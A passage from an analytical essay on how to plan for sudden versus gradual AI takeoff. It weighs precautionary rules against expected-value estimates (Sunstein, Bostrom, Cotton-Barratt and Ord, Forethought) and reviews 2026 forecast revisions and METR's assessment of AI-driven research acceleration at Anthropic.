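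In Sunstein's most damaging example against maximin, a society faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of extremely bad but not catastrophic hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. It can remove any of them at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent a harm that is almost certain. Someone who demands all available effort against a sudden takeoff because its probability is unknown would have to demand the same for every other credible catastrophe.

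In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it would probably reduce well-being. He allowed four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports removing the worst case. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. His 2024 essay mostly develops one of these exceptions, though it sounds friendlier to the rule. It concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more is imprudent.

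### Cheap preparation and a halt

Suppose a government requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents and signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and writes a plan for how each ministry would respond. These measures take some staff time and reduce commercial secrecy. If takeoff turns out to be gradual, the country has lost little by preparing, so the condition that there is little to gain from not preparing is roughly met. Without the measures, officials would have to improvise if takeoff lasted only six months, and they could reasonably find that unacceptable.

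The case is weaker on whether the plan would work. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and the response to COVID-19 was ineffective as a result. A response plan written for one imagined takeoff could fail in the same way. If the plan is cheap and works, it will usually pass an expected-value test too. The precautionary argument then mainly gives people who distrust probabilities a reason to support a policy that others support because of its expected value.

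Halting AI is much harder to defend this way. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the institute's polling found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The think tank American Enterprise Institute objected that if the United States stopped alone, it would delay innovation and give China an enormous advantage.

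If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people who gave it up would lose far more than "very little". A supporter of the statement can answer that it covers only superintelligence, so people would keep the benefits of weaker AI, and that the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. The main harm would then come from delay, and the remaining disagreement would be about how large that harm is.

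### Catastrophe on both sides

A precautionary principle gives no clear answer when both action and inaction could end in disaster. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug, though patients will die without it. The same problem arises with research on dangerous pathogens, which might stop the next pandemic or start it, and with AI, which might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

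Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, built a model of this problem. It covers when to launch superintelligence, which is a question of timelines and deliberate delay and not of takeoff speed, although a pause just before the launch would make the takeoff longer. Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive now. He assumed that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching now is better for life expectancy than never launching when

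(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, since waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. In the basic version of Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, while people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

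t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less. For a technology that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today, the formula gives these delays:

| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom found long delays worthwhile only when the initial risk was very high and safety progress was neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. This pattern held when he changed other assumptions, although valuing distant years less or assuming people are more averse to risk usually lengthened the delay, and assuming a better quality of life after the launch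 shortened it.

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. They make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, and then run out of easy improvements. For many of the settings he tried, the best policy was to pause for a few months or years once the system was finished, which he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes. It might also help to cause the sudden takeoff it was meant to prevent, because chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and AI could then advance explosively when it ended. He said the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

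### Replies open to a defender of precaution

The paper angered some of Bostrom's longtime readers. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called its position abhorrent and was shocked that it came from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The most important reply is that Bostrom set aside the interests of future generations. He acknowledged that his own earlier work had shown even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

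The difference can be large. Suppose a planner cares only whether humanity survives to have a long future, and that without superintelligence there is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula (with m₀ = 0.001 and m₁ = 0) gives a delay of about 38 years instead of nine, and a launch risk of just under 1 percent instead of 19. The longer delay makes sense only if safety research keeps improving for decades, which Bostrom doubts. Some risk may still be acceptable when future people count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

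A defender of precaution can also reject life expectancy as the measure. Bostrom noted that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then pass the test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, so the test leaves out something they care about.

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a position between maximin and expected value. She argued that when officials don't know how much risk other people would accept, they should assume that those people are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. They should therefore give extra weight to worse outcomes while still counting the costs of precaution. For an option with two possible outcomes, the value is

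worst + r(q) × (best − worst)

where q is the probability of the better outcome. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious planner might use r(q) = q² instead. With the payoffs of options A, B and C, she would drop plan B for the mixed plan once the chance of a sudden takeoff passed 14 percent, instead of 26, and would adopt A above 50 percent, instead of 75. Buchak's rule makes a real difference to the plan without making the odds irrelevant, but a planner needs probabilities to use it.

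The possibility of unpleasant surprises is another argument for caution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends on possibilities nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks underestimates the risk of the unfamiliar option. The paper therefore adds a weighted catch-all scenario for every possibility the analysis leaves out. The familiar option is the better choice if its weighted advantage in the catch-all scenario is larger than its weighted disadvantage in the listed scenarios.

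This supports caution about AI only if AI's surprises would be mostly bad. The legal scholar Arden Rowell points out in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* that researchers have written a great deal about managing possible catastrophes but have no comparable literature on possible "miracles", such as a cure for cancer.

*The Precautionary Principle (with application to the genetic modification of organisms)* proposes limiting precaution to threats of total and irreversible failure. A defender can use this limit to avoid Sunstein's problem of too many hazards, and human extinction would clearly remain on the shorter list. But people can sincerely believe that a new technology threatens ruin and be wrong. The paper applies its principle to genetically modified organisms. Gardiner also thought that genetically modified crops fitted his principle, and by 2024 Sunstein considered that example badly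 out of date.

Finally, a defender can accept Bostrom's main result and still argue for early preparation. A company or government that wants to pause for six months once superintelligence is within reach will need safety tests, legal powers and probably an agreement with its rivals, and it can't create all of these during the pause. It will also need to decide when to end the pause. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more danger from later development than the company's existing systems create during that month.

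### One decision or a whole series

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a difficulty that remains even if everyone accepts precaution. Suppose regulators act against anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies release 100 AI systems that each have a 0.1 percent chance. Each release falls below the threshold and brings benefits, so regulators who judge them one at a time should allow them all. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent, so regulators who consider the whole series should act. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each release or the whole series, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given their record on climate change.

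The difficulty may be worse in a gradual takeoff. In a sudden takeoff, a single decision, such as letting AI systems take over a company's research, might be dangerous enough to cross the threshold. In a gradual one, the same total risk could come from thousands of decisions over many years, each too small to cross the threshold.

Vredenburgh also uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as AI spreads through politics, the economy and the military and makes them more fragile, until a shock brings them down, as happens in a financial crisis. An accumulative catastrophe could happen in a gradual takeoff, so a planner who follows maximin can't assume that the worst case is a sudden takeoff. This kind of catastrophe also calls for different preparations. Vredenburgh recommends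 monitoring how resilient these systems are, much as central banks use stress tests to estimate how a sudden shock would affect commercial banks.

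## Expected-value estimates of where effort matters most

Planners deciding where to put their effort have to consider both the probability of each case and its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that case occurs. If early work would achieve far more in a sudden takeoff than in a gradual one, preparing for the sudden one can have the higher expected value even when a sudden takeoff is unlikely.

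Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a gradual takeoff was more desirable, but they recommended that safety researchers generally focus on a sudden one. They expected other people to do so much safety work during a gradual takeoff that a project finished today would be a tiny part of the total. A sudden takeoff would leave no time for that extra work, so today's researchers would have done a large share of the total.

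### The value of one more unit of work

The argument assumes that extra work on a problem achieves less when many people have already worked on it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns. A problem whose difficulty is very uncertain might take 10 units of work, or 1,000, or 100,000. If each tenfold range of difficulty is equally likely, each tenfold increase in total work raises the chance of success by the same amount. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done before the solution is needed.

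Suppose making AI safe takes between one and a million units of work, with the probability spread evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range. The chance of success with x units is then log₁₀(x)/6. Suppose also that a sudden takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and leaves time for 100 units of work in total, while a gradual one has a probability of 0.8 and leaves time for 10,000. These numbers are illustrative.

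| | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total work | 100 units | 10,000 units |
| Chance of success | 33% | 67% |
| Gain from one more unit, if this case occurs | 0.072 percentage points | 0.00072 percentage points |
| The same gain multiplied by the probability | 0.0145 points | 0.00058 points |

A unit of work aimed at the sudden case is worth 25 times as much as one aimed at the gradual case, although the sudden case is only a quarter as likely. The two kinds of work would be equally valuable if the probability of a sudden takeoff were 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is quite unlikely could therefore still prepare for it first, without using maximin or any other worst-case rule.

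The calculation applies to one more unit of work, not the whole budget. As people move into work on the sudden case, its advantage shrinks, disappearing when the total there reaches 2,500 units. Human researchers alone might never reach that total, but an automated workforce as large as Chan and colleagues expect could. If even a small part of its labour went into trustworthy safety research during a sudden takeoff, early human work would lose most of its extra value.

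Work might also be less effective in a sudden takeoff, when researchers have less chance to correct their methods. If a severe discount made each unit of work only a fiftieth as effective there, the 25-fold advantage would become a half, and work on the gradual case would be worth twice as much. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord suggested that specific research done long before it is needed could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, since it may address the wrong problem. But early work has this drawback whether takeoff is sudden or gradual, and a discount that is the same in both cases cancels out. The result would reverse only if an additional discount of more than 25-fold applied to sudden takeoff alone.

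### Technical work and strategy

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people doing technical safety research may reasonably assume that takeoff will be sudden, since their early work matters most in that case. They concluded that people choosing a strategy should not assume this, because their decisions may change how likely a sudden takeoff is.

In the worked example, the chance of success is 33 percent in a sudden takeoff and 67 percent in a gradual one. A policy that lowered the probability of a sudden takeoff from 20 to 19 percent would raise the overall chance of success by a third of a percentage point. To match that gain, researchers would have to add about 26 units of work to the sudden case, more than a quarter of the total they would otherwise do there. A strategist who assumed a sudden takeoff would see no benefit in the policy, because she would already have set the probability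 of a sudden takeoff at 100 percent.

The two illustrated the point with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. They expected it to be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal design, so it would be a bad choice for anyone who assumed a sudden takeoff. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. They concluded that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach. They also worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improvement might encourage people to build self-improving AI.

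### When the likelier case deserves the effort

Planning for a sudden takeoff has high leverage only if the plan has some chance of working in one. A participant in an online discussion gave an example in which gradual takeoff has a probability of 80 percent. One plan works half the time in a gradual takeoff and never in a sudden one, while another works 5 percent of the time in either. The first has a 40 percent chance of success overall and the second has 5 percent. The second is better only if the probability of a sudden takeoff is above 90 percent. The example gives a reason to plan for a gradual takeoff other than avoiding a frightening thought, which some people suspect is the only motive.

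The estimate leaves out what would happen if the planner did nothing, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord did consider. In a gradual takeoff, other people might carry out the first plan without her. If they were more than about 92 percent likely to do so, and the two plans succeeded or failed independently, she would do more good by taking on the second plan, which nobody else would try.

Even in a gradual takeoff, some problems may attract little work. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers, but less reason to fix faults that customers cannot see. If a problem would receive only 100 units of work however long takeoff lasted, work on it would be worth four times as much in the gradual case, because a gradual takeoff is more likely.

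Early work can also attract more people, which often favours the gradual case. In his 2014 essay, Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. Suppose a unit of training for researchers leads to 100 more units of research in a gradual takeoff, but none in a sudden one because the trainees would not be ready in time. That unit is worth four times as much as a unit of direct research aimed at the sudden case. Someone could therefore accept all the numbers in the table and still choose to build the field for a gradual takeoff.

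Cotton-Barratt had found a similar reversal when he compared timelines. He called the problem S if human-level AI arrived within 20 years of 2015 and L if it arrived in the 50 years after that. For direct work, he compared the value v of an extra unit on each problem with the formula

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that it would receive. He collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Early arrival was thought much less likely, but work on it was worth about three times as much.

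His other model assumed that attention to each problem grows exponentially. If someone makes a field 1 percent larger today, it will still be 1 percent larger at the deadline, whether that is in ten years or fifty. With logarithmic returns, the 1 percent is equally valuable at either date, so the total future work does not affect the comparison. The comparison depends instead on how much work people have already done, because enlarging a small field by 1 percent takes less effort. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on later arrival was now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and thought a very good opportunity in either scenario would often be better than a typical one in the other.

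### The value of the future that people save

These calculations treat success as equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) drops that assumption. It compares timelines rather than takeoff speeds, using three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Forethought estimates the value of work to prevent AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover. It estimates the value of other work to improve the future, such as preventing a coup, by multiplying the improvement by the probability that there is no takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then rules forever, and preventing the dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over first.

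Two researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated the value of the future by assuming that nearly all of it lies in outcomes close to the best possible. They then guessed the probability of avoiding each of four obstacles to such an outcome, assuming no takeover and that people had avoided the earlier obstacles. Each cell below gives Mia's estimate first and Will's second, with percentages rounded.

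| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
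| Value of the future, as stated in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 percent more than in the 2045 one. (Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, which would lower the top of the second range to about 75 percent.) The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because a tiny group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence. The two researchers agree fairly well about the ratios but much less about the values themselves, with Mia's three to five times as high as Will's.

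The best date to plan for depends on what a person can contribute. If takeoff is equally likely in 2027 and 2035, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 instead if she could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this condition. Funders probably would not, because there is so little time to start organisations or train people before 2028 that there are few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars by then. They do better to aim at about 2035, when they might also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. People trying to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk should tentatively plan for still later dates, because Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely then, so their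 work is more likely to matter.

Whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2045 does not determine whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. Forethought does expect later arrival to bring a slower takeoff. Better software can speed up AI research faster than better chip designs or new chip factories can, and AI will probably automate the software work first, so an early takeoff would rely on the fastest of these processes. If AI is hard to improve, that would also both delay its arrival and slow the takeoff. But by Altman's reasoning, a late arrival would let unused computing power accumulate, which could make takeoff faster. Some of the inputs also depend on the calendar date rather than the speed of takeoff. For example, China may need until 2045 to overtake American companies, and a gradual takeoff from 2027 to 2032 would not give it that long.

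The method can still help with takeoff speed. Suppose a sudden takeoff gives a few people most of the power, so that even if people keep control of AI, the future is worth only half as much as after a gradual takeoff. Forethought's correction would then cut the advantage in the worked example from 25-fold to 12.5-fold, but would not reverse the result.

### Hedging and betting

Ord now argues that planners should consider the whole range of dates on which AI might transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 percent interval from three years to a hundred. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals, and that are doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His essay is about timelines, but a slow takeoff would also delay transformative AI.

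Ord distinguishes between hedging against early arrival and betting on it. Hedging means giving a scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because people would be least prepared for it. Someone who bets on early arrival acts almost as if it were certain. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more, but he suspects that AI safety specialists have already started to bet.

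Ord compares the problem to a volcano that experts think might erupt within a year or only after ten. A nearby town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Different people can do these jobs. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he recommended that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise in whatever suits them best.

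Slow projects lose less from this uncertainty than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to reach enough readers to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, but an organisation or a new research field that would do ten times as much good as the alternative would still be the better choice. He also warned against rejecting such projects for fear of feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives first, since starting one could still have been the right decision.

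The 80 percent figure assumes that effort would achieve as much in the early cases as in the late ones. If effort were three times as valuable when AI arrived within five years, those cases would account for 43 percent of the total value despite having only a fifth of the probability, and the book would keep only 57 percent. Ord accepts the general point, since he thinks AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they have considered all this.

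A post in the newsletter Multiplier shows how leverage can change a personal decision. It starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that people will make 15 percent of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036 and 40 percent later. The post multiplies the first share by three and the last by a third, because early work is more neglected and easier to target. After rescaling, the period before 2029 has 44 percent of the weight instead of 15 percent.

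Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036. Without the multipliers, she gives up 15 points and gains 40 percent of 45, or 18, so she should enrol. With them, she gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so she should start work at once. Any multiplier above 1.2 on the early period would change her decision. The post's author took the figure of three from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says the multipliers are quite possibly totally wrong.

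### How much depends on the inputs

The estimates from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues varied enough to support opposite conclusions. In his formula for direct work, using all their lowest guesses makes work on later arrival about eight times as valuable as work on early arrival, while using all their highest guesses makes work on early arrival about 150 times as valuable as work on later arrival. Each set may combine guesses from different people, but he noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might be enough to reverse the recommendation. Forethought's researchers described several of the inputs to their own table as "illegible guesses" and said that they might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

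The assumption about returns may matter even more than the numbers. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argued that logarithmic returns are a good approximation for a field with many separate problems, if the problems vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. He warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Safety research might still be near its beginning if a sudden takeoff came soon.

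Funders also use other curves. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns but modelled those of the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve on which the value of an extra unit falls as x^(−0.375). In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled the chance of success as an S-shaped function of how prepared people are, so the first and last efforts achieve little and those in between achieve a lot.

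The table below keeps the probabilities and totals from the worked example and changes only the curve. The last two curves are illustrative.

| Chance of success, or value of an extra unit | Better case for an extra unit | Sudden takeoff is better if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | Sudden, by 25 to 1 | 1% |
| Extra unit worth x^(−0.375) | Sudden, by 1.4 to 1 | 15% |
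| Chance of success x/(x + 10,000) | Almost equal | 20% |
| Chance of success x²/(x² + 10,000²) | Gradual, by 100 to 1 | 96% |

In the last row, 100 units of work are far too few to solve the problem, so one more hardly helps. At 10,000 units the chance of solving it is even, and each extra unit makes more difference. Cook and Corlouer's model shows how this can affect a budget. If human-level AI was likely to arrive by about 2030, they advised funders to spend faster when safety was hard than when it was easy, at roughly 35 percent of their capital a year instead of 25. If it was likely to arrive in 2040 or 2050, they advised spending more slowly when safety was hard. A funder who can't yet pay for enough work to reach the steep part of the curve may do better to save until she can.

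A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay raised the same difficulty, asking whether their advice depended on where people stood on such a curve. The reply was that planners could be confident of a steep S-curve only if they understood the problem very well, and that with vaguer knowledge they should spread their guesses about its difficulty widely, which gives roughly logarithmic returns. That is a good reason to start with the logarithmic curve, but it means the 1 percent threshold follows largely from not knowing how hard the problem is. A planner who learned more about its difficulty could reach a very different threshold without learning anything new about the speed of takeoff.

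## How well takeoff speed can be forecast

Expected-value planning requires a probability for each takeoff speed, but Sarma and colleagues consider AI forecasting as a whole immature. Too few forecasts have come due to show how reliable the forecasters are, and leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years. Expert survey estimates are unstable even for timelines. In the most recent large survey that the RAND study covers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

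A planner can still learn from how forecasts change when new evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project is a good group to follow because it publishes its model and publicly revises its forecasts every few months. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

### A year of revisions

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's own model was slower than its scenario. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

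*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's median estimate of takeoff time, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. A one-year takeoff is on the border between sudden and gradual, so a small revision could move Kokotajlo's estimate from one class to the other.

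In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward the forecast arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The forecasters now thought this length was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut was a judgement, and it would have brought his forecast forward even if the doubling time had stayed the same.

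The forecast dates moved only slightly in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident. Their ranges were still very wide, and they assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

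| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also added a delay to the model, because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

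Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Such an AI could replace a company's whole research staff and do better than the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland had given only a 10 percent chance that even coding would be automated by June 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts are of dates rather than takeoff speed, but if the superhuman researcher and the AI able to automate white-collar work both arrived in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

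### What METR found at Anthropic

The forecasters named METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest reason for the change. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

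The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

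METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. For example, in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

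From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (AI accounts for four-fifths of the extra 0.9 in the measured 1.9, or 0.72.) Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, the safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). But if 1.4 is the better measure of the overall acceleration and AI still accounts for 80 percent of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3, which is within Greenblatt's range. So how surprising the result is depends partly on whose models METR should count.

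Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, so they have to take METR's word on what is causing the acceleration and whether anything will stop it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of what the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz, they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

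Experts also disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed its own warning lines. The company's safety policy sets one line at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

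### From faster researchers to faster AI

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which AI ability depends on software quality and the computing power used for training. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

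Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

speed of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

where each quantity is a multiple of its earlier trend. To triple the speed of software progress with no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to become nine times as productive. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gives a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their own work about 12 times as fast.

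Whether progress then accelerates further depends on the returns to research effort, that is, on how λ compares with β in Chan and colleagues' equation. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. Another simple model, which Lifland and colleagues credit to Tom Davidson, gives about the same time but assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

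Tasks that are hard to automate limit how productive research labour can become. If people must do 10 percent of the work at their old speed, productivity can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. The table below applies Cotra's formula to such limits. The calculation assumes that software contributed between half and two-thirds of past progress and that computing power stays on trend, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

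| Share of research work that AI cannot speed up | Largest speed-up of research labour | Largest speed-up of total AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 5.5 to 7 times |

METR's estimate of a doubling is consistent with both a plateau and the beginning of an explosion. If 10 percent of the work can't be automated, Anthropic may already be close to the ceiling. If only 1 percent can't be, AI progress could become several times faster than it is now. Researchers at Anthropic might be able to tell which is closer to the truth, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures.

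### Doubts about the November forecast

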